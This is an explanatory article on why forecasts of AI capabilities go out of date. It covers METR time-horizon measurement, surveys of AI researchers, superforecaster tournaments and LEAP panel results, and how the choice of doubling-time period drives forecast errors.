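# Why forecasts of AI capabilities go out of date, and how the standards for general intelligence change

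## What a capability forecast consists of, and how it goes out of date

A capability forecast is a dated or probabilistic statement about what artificial intelligence (AI) systems will be able to do. Examples are "AI will write most commercial software by 2030" and "there is a 20% chance that some system passes this exam before July". Researchers, AI companies, prediction markets and government advisers publish them, and investors and legislators act on them. Many lose their value within months. This can happen because AI systems improve faster or slower than the forecaster assumed, or because the test, milestone or definition changes before the date arrives, even if the systems do roughly what the forecaster expected.

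### The parts of a forecast

In March 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) revisited a forecast made seven weeks earlier. On 14 January, Cotra, who works at METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, had predicted how long a software task the best AI would manage by the end of the year, measured in the hours a human engineer would need. The best system in January, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, succeeded about half the time at five-hour tasks. That task length had been doubling a little less than twice a year, which would bring it to somewhat under 20 hours by December. Because recent growth looked faster than the long-run trend, Cotra predicted 24 hours.

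Cotra wanted to know how good AI will be at software engineering, which is the target of this forecast. Small changes in the target can move a date by decades. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study for the research organisation RAND, cites a survey of AI researchers in which the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047. In the same survey, the median date for the full automation of labour, which also requires the economy to adopt the machines, was 2116.

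Nobody can directly observe whether an AI is "good at software engineering", so forecasts nearly always use a proxy, something countable that stands in for the target. Cotra used METR's task-length figure. A proxy can differ greatly from its target. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared task lengths extrapolated from METR's chart with figures that OpenAI and Google had published on real work inside their own companies. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated lengths were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's, though these ratios are rough because Naam had to convert through a second index of AI ability. Even so, a forecast can be right about the METR number and still mislead someone who wants to know about office work.

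Resolution criteria are the written conditions that decide whether a forecast came true. For a forecast like Cotra's, they would have to specify whose estimate counts, which set of tasks it is based on, the deadline, and whether an unreleased model qualifies. Without these details, two people could disagree at the end of the year about whether the forecast came true.

The next part of a forecast is the probability distribution. Cotra gave a 20th percentile of about 15 hours, a median of 24 and an 80th percentile of about 40. This means Cotra saw a 20% chance of a figure below 15 hours, a 30% chance of one between 15 and 24, a 30% chance of one between 24 and 40, and a 20% chance of a higher one. A result of 38 hours would be far from the median but still between the 20th and 80th percentiles. A median can also summarize the forecasts of a group. If five forecasters name 2028, 2029, 2031,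 2040 and 2075 for some milestone, their median forecast is 2031, the middle answer. Their average is about 2041, because one very late answer pulls it up. Neither number shows that the answers span 47 years, so a median is not very informative without a range.

Last, a forecast has an information date, which is the date of the latest news the forecaster took into account. This can be well before the forecast is published. The survey that Sarma and colleagues cite appeared in a journal in October 2025, but the researchers answered it in 2023.

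### Benchmarks and time horizons

Most measures of AI are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, such as 500 questions scored by the share a system answers correctly. When the best systems all score close to the maximum, the benchmark is saturated and no longer distinguishes between them. Two systems at 98% may differ greatly in ability, and the missing 2% may come from faulty questions. Forecasters have little left to predict on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, or ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of the company's September 2026 model, lists scores of 98% on the first and 99.9% on the second.

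METR's answer was the time horizon, a scale with no built-in upper limit. It is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI system completes with a stated success rate, usually 50%. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced it with 170 tasks, mostly in software and machine learning. One of the shortest, which takes a person three seconds, is to identify which of four files is a shell script. A nine-minute task is to find and fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation. An eight-hour task is to make a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster.

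To measure how long the tasks take, Kwa and colleagues timed skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, on most of them. They took the geometric mean of the successful times, a kind of average less affected by one very slow attempt, and used researchers' estimates for 21 tasks without a usable human time. Each AI model then attempted every task about eight times in a harness (the software that supplies its tools, memory and instructions), and each attempt counted as a success or a failure.

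Plotted against the logarithm of task length, success rates fall from near 100% on the shortest tasks towards zero on the longest. Kwa and colleagues fitted an S-shaped curve to each system's results:

$$p = \sigma\big(\beta(\log h - \log t)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Here $p$ is the chance of success, $t$ is the time the task takes a human, and the analysts estimate $h$ and $\beta$ for each system. When $t$ equals $h$, the expression in brackets is zero, and $\sigma(0)$ is one half. So $h$ is the time horizon, the task length at which the chance of success is 50%. $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Because the scale is logarithmic, the step from 10 to 20 minutes is the same size as the step from 5 to 10 hours.

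An 80% threshold gives a much shorter figure, and the formula shows by how much. Setting $p$ to 0.8 and solving for $t$ gives

$$t_{80} = h\left(\tfrac{1}{4}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

With $\beta = 1$, the 80% horizon would be a quarter of the 50% horizon. Real curves are usually flatter. tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, relayed METR's figures for OpenAI's GPT-5 of 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%. For Claude Opus 4.6, METR's (2026) analysis of modelling choices implies about 12 hours at 50% and roughly 70 minutes at 80%, which corresponds to a $\beta$ of about 0.6.

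The curves are flat because the time a task takes a human only loosely predicts how hard it is for a model. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR's page of estimates, reports that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take humans between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. GPT-5 reaches an 80% success rate only at shorter task lengths, where there are few tasks it always fails.

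Odd failures on very easy tasks flatten the fitted curve further, which can raise the headline number, the 50% horizon. When METR replaced every failure by Opus 4.6 on tasks under 15 minutes with a success, the 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over two hours, but the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take a person; the AI usually finishes much faster. A horizon measured on one kind of work also does not carry over to other kinds. In a January note on the limits of the method, METR (2026) reported horizons 40 to 100 times shorter on tasks that require a model to operate a computer by sight. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 METR tasks and found that difficulty for AI barely rises as the time a person needs goes from 2 to 30 minutes. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is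 therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains.

The estimates are also imprecise, particularly for the longest horizons. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. A model's estimated horizon can also change even if the model doesn't. When METR (2026) enlarged its task suite in January, the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% and the estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. The new suite had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had timed humans on only 5 of them and estimated the times for the rest.

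A forecast of how fast time horizons grow is more reliable than a forecast of the exact horizon in a given month. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) carried the uncertainty in human times through the whole calculation. A systematic error as large as the usual spread between people changed the horizons by a factor of 2.3, but the time a horizon takes to double changed by less than 10% in every variation.

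### Artificial general intelligence

The milestone that attracts the most forecasts, artificial general intelligence (AGI), has no measure of this kind. The term loosely means AI with broad and roughly human-level ability. The physicist Mark Gubrud used it in 1997 in a paper on military automation and the risks of new technology, but hardly anyone noticed. According to *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu, a group of researchers planning a book in 2001 wanted a name for the field's original ambition, as distinct from chess programs and spam filters. Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, suggested "artificial general intelligence", and the group settled on it in 2002. Gubrud pointed out his earlier use in an online discussion around 2005. Ben Goertzel, another early promoter of the term, told Musser, in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*,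 that in the 1990s anyone who talked of building thinking machines passed for "a nutcase". The name was used to rally people who wanted to try anyway, which didn't require a test of success. There is no agreed test, and depending on the definition, the date of AGI's arrival still ranges from several years ago to well in the future.

### Wrong, superseded and redefined forecasts

When people say that a forecast "didn't hold up", they may mean any of three things. One is that it was wrong. Suppose that in January 2024 a forecaster is 95% sure that no AI system will score above 60% on an accountancy exam that year, and in October a system scores 82% on the same exam under the same rules. A colleague who was 95% sure of a score above 80% would also be wrong if the best result by December was 55%. How wrong a forecast is depends on its stated confidence. One miss is only weak evidence against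 a forecaster who was 60% sure, and it would take many such forecasts to show whether that person's probabilities were any good.

Now suppose that the forecaster gives a median date for a score of 90%. The best score in January 2024 is 40% and scores have been rising by ten points a year, so the forecaster calculates 2029. In May a new system scores 75%. The forecast was reasonable in January and hasn't been proved wrong, but the same calculation now gives late 2025. New information has superseded the forecast, so it would be a mistake to still quote 2029 in June. Other news could have pushed the date back, for example if the yearly gains had depended on a stock of training data that then ran out.

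*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* describes its authors' earlier forecast of time horizons for models that answer without first writing out their reasoning. The median forecast, based on data up to April 2026, was that these horizons would pass 7 minutes by 2028. GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, probably has a time horizon of 15 to 40 minutes.

A redefined forecast is harder to spot. Suppose someone predicts in 2024 "an AI accountant by 2027", meaning a system that scores 90% on the exam, and a system does so in 2026. By then the profession has seen that the exam was a poor proxy, and uses "AI accountant" for a system that can keep a firm's books for a year without supervision. New forecasts give a date of 2031. The change from 2027 to 2031 looks like a four-year delay, but nothing slowed down. The old forecast came true early on its own criteria, and the new one is about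 something harder. The new meaning may be perfectly reasonable, but the two dates can't reasonably be compared.

A real forecast can run into more than one of these problems, as Cotra's did. In early March, after correcting a mistake in its statistical model, METR estimated about 12 hours for Opus 4.6. On 5 March, Cotra guessed that models would reach more than 100 hours by the end of the year, if anyone could still measure it. In May, METR warned that its suite gave unreliable results above 16 hours, so Cotra's January median of 24 hours was beyond what the suite could reliably measure. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented METR's results from a new suite with much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reported that these results put recent models, including GPT-6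 Astra, at tasks of about a working week. If a working week is 40 hours, that matches Cotra's 80th percentile from January and is well below the March guess. But most of the human times in the new suite are estimates, and whether the suite counts as the same measure depends on the forecast's resolution criteria.

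## How past forecasts compare with what happened

Cotra's forecast was one person's estimate of one number, but researchers have also collected forecasts from hundreds or thousands of people at a time. Enough of the forecast dates have now passed to compare these predictions with what happened. Since about 2022, most such groups have underestimated how fast AI would improve on tests, especially in mathematics. Many well-known predictions by individuals overestimated AI progress, and some group forecasts overestimated AI's effects outside the laboratory.

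### Surveys of AI researchers

The longest series of surveys comes from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley that surveys people who publish at leading AI conferences. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) covers the 2016 survey, which 352 of 1,634 authors answered (21%). About 740 researchers answered in 2022 and 2,778 in the autumn of 2023, and *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* covers the 2024 survey. The main question is when "high-level machine intelligence" will exist, meaning that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

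Each respondent supplies three points, such as the years by which the chance reaches 10%, 50% and 90%. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, fitted a smooth curve to each person's three points and averaged the curves:

$$F(t)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}F_i(t)$$

Here $F_i(t)$ is the probability that respondent $i$ gives to the milestone arriving by year $t$, and $N$ is the number of respondents. The published date is the year in which $F$ reaches one half, which may differ from the date the middle respondent would name.

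That date was 2061 in the 2016 survey and 2060 in the 2022 survey. In 2023, after the releases of ChatGPT and GPT-4, it jumped to 2047. Forecasts for narrower abilities moved much less. Of the 32 tasks in both the 2022 and 2023 surveys, 21 moved earlier and 11 moved later, and the average change was one year. The 2023 survey drew on six conferences and journals instead of two, but Grace and colleagues found that this made no notable difference. Sarma and colleagues leave open whether the jump reflects evidence or forecasters' old habit of placing AGI 15 to 25 years ahead, a range that includes the 24 years from 2023 to 2047.

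Seven years of AI progress changed the forecasts less than the wording of the question does. The 2047 date mentioned earlier came from respondents who were asked about all tasks, and the 2116 date from respondents who were asked about all occupations. A machine that can do every task can presumably do every job, so the two dates should be nearly the same. Both groups were told to consider only feasibility, so the time needed to adopt new machines shouldn't explain the gap, although some respondents may have ignored this instruction.

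Forecasts also depend on the form of the answer. Respondents who named the year for a given probability put high-level machine intelligence 17 years away, while those who gave the probability for a given year put it 34 years away. Grace and colleagues don't know which form is more accurate and weighted them equally, so 2047 is a compromise between roughly 2040 and 2057.

Nobody can score those dates yet, but the surveys also cover milestones that AI has since reached. In *Through a Glass Darkly* (2023), Alexander graded the 2016 forecasts for 32 milestones, such as transcribing speech and folding laundry. Six had come earlier than the researchers' median date and six were late. The researchers had expected AI to write a decent high-school history essay in 2023, and Alexander judged that it did so that year. They were badly wrong about only one milestone, having been 90% sure that AI would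 beat the best human players of the video game Angry Birds by 2023.

The 2022 forecasts did much worse. By Alexander's count, AI had reached nine of the same milestones, all before the median forecast date. The researchers had given eight of them less than a 10% chance of happening so early. Some had already happened before the survey. For example, the researchers expected a program to beat champion poker players in 2027, but one had done so in 2019. ChatGPT appeared three months after the survey and met five more milestones, which the researchers had expected to take four to ten years.

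None of the nine milestones was late, but none could have been in 2023, because the earliest median date in the 2022 survey was 2024. The eight very early arrivals are better evidence. If each of the 32 milestones had less than a 10% chance of arriving so soon, one would expect about three at most. But a single product accounted for five of the nine, so the early arrivals were closer to one large surprise than to several separate ones.

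Alexander suspects that many respondents choose a number of years that sounds reasonable, such as six for something hard but not impossible, and give the same number whenever they are asked. Between the two surveys, which were six years apart, the median milestone date moved three years later. It would not have moved if respondents had held to fixed dates and learned nothing new, and it would have moved six years if they had simply repeated the same number of years. If he is right, the 2016 forecasts did well partly by luck, because AI happened to reach the medium-hard tasks about six years later.

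### Tournaments and expert panels

AI researchers are not necessarily good forecasters, so other projects recruited people with a record of accurate predictions. In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, had professional forecasters predict the best scores AI systems would achieve on several benchmarks. One was MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems on which the best system then scored about 7%. Another was MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects.

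Steinhardt's *AI Forecasting: One Year In* (2022) compared the forecasts for 30 June 2022 with the results. The forecasters had predicted a best score of 12.7% on MATH, and the actual best was 50.3%. On MMLU they had predicted 57.1%, and the best score was 67.5%. Progress in recognising actions in videos was about as fast as they expected, but progress in making image classifiers robust to deliberate tampering was slower than expected.

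The forecast's error on MATH depended on the deadline. The 50.3% score came from Minerva, a Google model that appeared at the very end of June. The best published score before Minerva was about 7%, so the same forecast would have been too high if the deadline had been a month earlier.

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a larger exercise in 2022 with 169 people, some of them experts on the subjects in question and others "superforecasters". Most superforecasters earned that name by ranking in the top 2% for accuracy in a geopolitical forecasting tournament. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the 38 questions, out of 172, whose outcomes were known. Four of these questions concerned AI, and the table gives the probability that each group had assigned to what happened.

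| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The Olympiad is a yearly contest for secondary-school students. Both groups thought an AI gold medal by 2025 very unlikely. The experts gave it an 8.6% chance, and an event with that probability should happen about one time in twelve, so their miss is much easier to excuse than the superforecasters'. The four outcomes are also related, because better reasoning in language models raised all of these scores. A forecaster who didn't expect that improvement would be wrong on all four.

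The same people were too optimistic about climate technology. Machines removed 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, while superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. A general reluctance to predict technological change therefore can't explain their errors on AI. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The typical individual in either group did worse than both a rule that predicted no change and a rule that extended the current trend.

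In June 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute launched the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which questions the same people regularly. According to the institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, the panel includes more than 330 experts from computer science, the AI industry, economics and policy, along with 60 superforecasters. Members of the public also answer. The experts take some care over their answers, spending a median of 44 minutes on each survey in the first three rounds, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025).

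The panel's short-range forecasts have still tended to be too low. In late 2025 the median expert expected the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% at the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. The advance may be smaller than this comparison suggests because, as a reader pointed out, the set had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 solved five, and earlier models had already solved three between them.

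In another round, between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the panel forecast the longest 80% time horizon that METR would report by the end of the year. The median forecasts were 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) notes that before the survey closed, METR published an estimate of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. This time the superforecasters expected faster progress than the experts did. They forecast an 80% horizon of eight hours in 2028, while the experts forecast it for 2030 and the public for 2037.

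Forecasters underestimated AI most in research mathematics. The Millennium Prize problems are seven famous questions, and the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for solving each. Mathematicians had solved only one by 2025. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, researchers expected AI to need about 27 years to solve long-standing problems of this kind. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) gives their median forecast in the December 2024 wave as about 2054. OpenAI solved one of the problems, the Navier–Stokes problem, with AI in September 2026. In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved another, the Riemann hypothesis, with the company's model Claude. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) describes a proof of 17 million lines in Lean, a language that lets a computer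 check every step.

LEAP had asked about these problems in August and September 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) gives the experts' median probabilities that AI would solve one or substantially help to solve one as 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. The 2027 figure looks too low but will probably score well, because a problem counts as solved only when the Clay Institute says so, and the institute waits at least two years after publication. Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who also works on LEAP, noticed this rule and gave 2% for 2027 but 40% for 2030, twice the experts' median. Some of the other low forecasts may also reflect the rule, so they are weaker evidence than the AI Impacts answers of what people thought AI could do.

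### Forecasts for 2025 and 2026

Forecasters who follow AI closely did better over a single year. Around the start of 2025, AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments, invited its readers to predict the state of AI at the end of the year, and 421 people took part. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, analysed the results with the survey's organisers. Most respondents came through the site's newsletter and its posts on X. Nearly three quarters said they had some professional or academic experience in AI, usually five years or less. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, much earlier than the researchers in the AI Impacts surveys expected. According to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, the group forecast is the median of the individual medians.

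| Question | At the time of the survey | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: open-ended machine-learning problems (1 = human experts) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified: repairs to real software | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench: cybersecurity competition tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld: simple tasks on a computer desktop | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics problems | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
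| OpenAI's risk level for cybersecurity | Low | 60% chance of a rise to medium | Rose |
| OpenAI's risk level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats | Medium | 30% chance of a rise to high | Rose |
| OpenAI's risk level for model autonomy | Low | 65% chance of a rise to medium | Rose |
| OpenAI's risk level for persuasion | Medium | 40% chance of a rise to high | OpenAI dropped the category |
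| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call computers or technology the country's most important problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

The forecasts for RE-Bench and FrontierMath were almost exactly right. The clearest miss among the benchmarks was Cybench. Epoch AI infers from respondents' reasons that some judged the tasks hard without looking at the existing trend. Others thought that companies wouldn't want to publish high scores on a test of hacking.

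The forecasters overestimated scores on SWE-bench Verified. Some reasonably argued that AI companies would train specifically for such a prominent test, and Epoch AI can't fully explain why scores didn't get closer to 90%. Faulty questions are probably not the reason, because the models Epoch AI has tested have together solved 87% of the problems.

The forecasts of risk levels are harder to judge. The median forecaster gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and OpenAI did raise it. That alone is a mild miss, but the respondents' written reasons are more informative. Many doubted that a model could meaningfully help people with only basic training to make such weapons, and by the end of the year GPT-5.2 appeared to have reached that level.

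The largest errors were in the questions about the wider world. Respondents expected very capable AI soon, but they typically predicted that AI companies' revenue would only double or triple. It grew about 4.8-fold, and an outdated starting figure in the questionnaire accounts for only part of the gap. Respondents also overestimated public concern, which rose slightly, to less than a third of the forecast.

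Cotra finished third in that survey. In January 2026, alongside the time-horizon forecast, Cotra predicted whether AI would manage ten tasks by the end of the year. Each of five areas had an easier task, with about an 80% chance, and a harder one, with about a 20% chance. Cotra scored the predictions as of 13 August on Planned Obsolescence (2026), with help from two AI models.

| Area | Easier task (80%) | Harder task (20%) |
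|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem of the 2026 Olympiad: done | Write a paper fit for a top journal: done in spirit |
| Playing games | Play Pokémon as well as a ten-year-old: done | Match a strong player with 50 hours' practice at Slay the Spire 2: not done |
| Making games | Make a passable two-hour visual novel: probably done | Make an excellent text game or visual novel: not done |
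| Video | Make a coherent four-minute film: close | Make a ten-minute film of festival quality: not done |
| Organising events | Plan a child's birthday party: unclear | Plan a wedding for 100 guests: far from done |

Several AI systems had earned full marks at the Olympiad in July. Whether AI could write a journal paper alone was a matter of judgement, because AI agents had by then settled more than a dozen open questions in mathematics, but some people doubted that they could explain the work well enough. Cotra saw an obvious market for AI wedding planning but no sign of a product, and blamed the agents' poor reliability and judgement.

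Cotra concluded that milestones were arriving 30% to 50% faster than predicted. A rough calculation supports this. The stated probabilities add up to five expected successes by the end of December, or about three by mid-August at an even pace, and Cotra's scoring gives about four by then. With only ten tasks, judging one differently would change the result a lot. Cotra also warned that the tasks had to be easy to specify, and that such tasks tend to be easier for AI.

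### Forecasts that overshot

Since the field began, some AI researchers have predicted faster progress than occurred. Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, wrote in *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management* (1965) that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. In 1985 computers couldn't reliably recognise speech or objects in a photograph, or do a plumber's job. Simon's milestone was close to what AI Impacts now calls high-level machine intelligence, and it remains unmet more than sixty years later. In 1958 Simon and a colleague, Allen Newell, had made a more specific prediction, that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997.

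In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, advised people to stop training as radiologists because he expected deep learning to outperform them within five years. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) marks this forecast as a miss. The number of radiologists in the United States grew from 30,723 in 2014 to 36,024 in 2023, and hospitals still have too few.

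The number of radiologists is only an indirect measure of what Hinton predicted, though. Hospitals might keep hiring radiologists even if software read scans better, since radiologists also carry out procedures and advise other doctors. The employment figures are strong evidence against Hinton's career advice, which would have kept students out of a profession with a shortage, but weaker evidence against his claim about reading scans.

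Elon Musk said in 2024 that AI would probably be smarter than any single human the following year. AI Forecast Ledger marks this forecast as missed too. Taylor, in *2025 in AI predictions*, calls it "mostly false" and adds that it is hard to grade because AI abilities are uneven. A model of late 2025 could state more facts than any person but couldn't do many things that an ordinary office worker can. During 2025 Musk said that superintelligence might arrive that year and, if not, would arrive in 2026 "for sure".

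Some of the overshooting forecasts that Taylor collected are easier to check. One person on X predicted that AI would score 75% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, by the end of 2025. The best score was 37.2%. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said in 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. Taylor judged that false in any sense that matters, but granted that it might be true if measured by lines of code. Another forecaster expected an AI agent called Manus to replace half of all white-collar jobs within six months.

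### Why the errors point in different directions

Taylor graded twelve predictions about 2025 and found that nine overestimated AI. Todd, who scored forecasts for the 18 months to October 2026, found that almost everyone underestimated it. They disagree largely because they looked at different forecasters. Taylor picked notable statements, and points out that people who make such statements about the near future are more likely to expect impressive AI. AI Forecast Ledger deliberately follows the loudest predictions, and one of its five settled forecasts has come true. Todd relied mainly on LEAP, whose members answer every question they are given, even when they have nothing striking to say.

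Surveys also have selection problems. Four in five researchers AI Impacts contacted in 2016 didn't reply, and people who think such forecasts are worthless may be the least likely to answer. In *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, a survey from before 2014 despite its later posting date, Bostrom and Müller (2025) reprint the letter in which they urged the field's hundred most-cited researchers to respond "even (or especially)" if they thought the exercise futile. Superforecasters earned their reputation mostly on geopolitical questions, where it is often right to assume that things will stay roughly as they are. That assumption makes forecasts too low when test scores rise from 7% to 50% in a year.

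People who expect rapid progress are not necessarily better forecasters. In the AI Digest survey, those who expected human-level machines by 2030 gave higher benchmark forecasts than the rest but were no more accurate. Todd found that the leaders of AI companies were mostly a little too optimistic. Advances they expected in six months tended to take between six and 18 months.

The accuracy of forecasts depends as much on which questions are asked as on who answers them. A forecast of the best score on a benchmark can be beaten by one good model from any of many competing companies, several of which may be training for that test, and a later bad model can't lower the record. A forecast that AI will plan a wedding, however, also depends on venues, caterers and a customer willing to trust the AI. Even so, not all forecasts about the wider economy were too high. Superforecasters on LEAP expected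 OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined revenue of $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, and the companies passed $100 billion in July. Todd and most other forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on employment or economic output.

Scoring forecasts before their deadlines also exaggerates how often they are too low. If someone predicts a score of 50% by December and a model reaches 60% in May, the forecast is known to be too low in May. But if scores stay at 30%, nobody can be sure it was too high until December. This affects Cotra's August review, Alexander's review of the 2022 survey, and Todd's review, which included forecasts for the end of 2026. It can't explain the results for MATH, MMLU or the AI Digest questions, because those deadlines had passed.

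People also remember a simple verdict better than the size of an error. Aidan McLau gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's reasoning models would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2025, and Taylor correctly marked this false. The Brier score, a common measure of accuracy, is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and McLau's forecast scores 0.36. The LEAP experts' 10% for 2027 will score 0.01 if the answer is no, which the two-year rule almost guarantees. But McLau was wrong about the date by roughly nine months, while the experts' figures for 2030 and 2040 imply that the probability reaches 50% sometime in the 2030s.

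## How extrapolated trends fail when the pace of progress changes

In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 exercise, a rule that extended the current trend beat the typical forecaster. Extending a trend works well while the pace holds, but if the pace changes, the error grows every month. The forecaster also has to choose how many years of past data to use when measuring the pace, and this choice can matter more than anything else in the forecast.

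### The arithmetic of doubling

If a time horizon doubles at a steady pace, its length after a time $t$ is

$$H(t) = H_0 \times 2^{t/d}$$

where $H_0$ is today's time horizon and $d$ is the doubling time. In January 2026, Cotra started from $H_0$ = 5 hours, the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5. METR's data offered three doubling times, depending on the period.

| Period used | Doubling time | End of 2026, counting from January | End of 2026, counting from 24 November 2025 |
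|---|---|---|---|
| 2019–2025 | 212 days | 16 hours | 19 hours |
| Since 2024 | 118 days | 43 hours | 53 hours |
| 2025 only | About 3.5 months | 54 hours | 68 hours |

Cotra's median forecast of 24 hours was much closer to the result that the long-run pace implied than to the results that the other two paces implied. Her 80th percentile was 40 hours, so she gave less than a 20% chance to the result that the pace since 2024 implied.

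Cotra later noticed a second mistake. The five-hour time horizon was for a model released on 24 November, so the calculation left out more than a month of growth. The last column corrects this, which raises the figures by 13% to 27%. Using the 2025 pace instead of the long-run pace more than triples the figure, so the choice of period accounts for most of the forecast's error.

In February, two and a half months after Opus 4.5, METR measured Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours. The long-run pace would have put it at 6.4 hours by then, and the 2025 pace at 8.2. On its own, this result couldn't show which pace was right, because its wide error range included both. By November the evidence was better. Faisal relays a report that the time horizon has been doubling about every 3.6 months. If GPT-6 Astra's working week means 40 hours, the time horizon doubled three times in the roughly ten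 months between Opus 4.5 and Astra. The long-run pace would have put it at between 13 and 14 hours in September, and the 2025 pace at 36.

Cotra concluded that the previous year would have been a better guide than the previous seven. That was true in this case, but a single year contains few models and may include a temporary burst. *METR Time Horizons*, a post about METR's January update, put the recent pace at about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024, but still forecast that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, because AI companies had recently begun to spend heavily on reinforcement learning, a kind of training. Such spending can grow very fast while it is small, but once it is a sizeable part of the budget it can't grow much faster than the budget. A doubling time of 3.6 months is still tenfold a year, so the slowdown hadn't appeared by November.

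An error in the starting point affects a forecast much less than an error in the pace does. If every time horizon were wrong by the factor of 2.3 that ErnestScribbler considered, AI would reach any given time horizon about four months earlier or later than forecast, at the current pace. But forecasts with doubling times of 3.5 months and seven months differ by a factor of 3.3 after one year, 11 after two years and 35 after three.

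### What changes a growth rate

AI companies can speed up progress by spending more on computing power. Researchers also find better algorithms, which achieve the same ability with less computation. Progress also comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and a program rewards its successes. This works best when a computer can check the answer. Companies used reinforcement learning to make reasoning models, starting with OpenAI's o1-preview in September 2024. These models work through a problem at length before answering, so they use more computation per answer. AI systems can also help with AI research.

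Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested whether the pace of progress had changed on four measures. It fitted eight types of curve to the early data and checked how well each predicted the results of later models. Progress had clearly sped up on three measures: METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics tests, and the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. A pair of separate straight lines described all three best. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models.

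The fourth measure, based on a set of machine-learning puzzles called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. Models get only five attempts at each puzzle and no outside tools, and companies have not focused their training on such conditions. But the WeirdML data covered only about a year before reasoning models appeared, so the analysis could easily have missed a change. Epoch AI also couldn't separate the possible causes of acceleration, because reinforcement learning, longer reasoning and more computation per answer all spread within a few months of each other.

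The three measures that sped up mostly cover programming and mathematics, where computers can check the answers. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, underestimated how much this would matter. According to *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, Greenblatt had expected AI to progress a little more slowly in 2026 than in 2025, but by the spring expected it to progress faster, partly because companies seemed likely to train much larger models.

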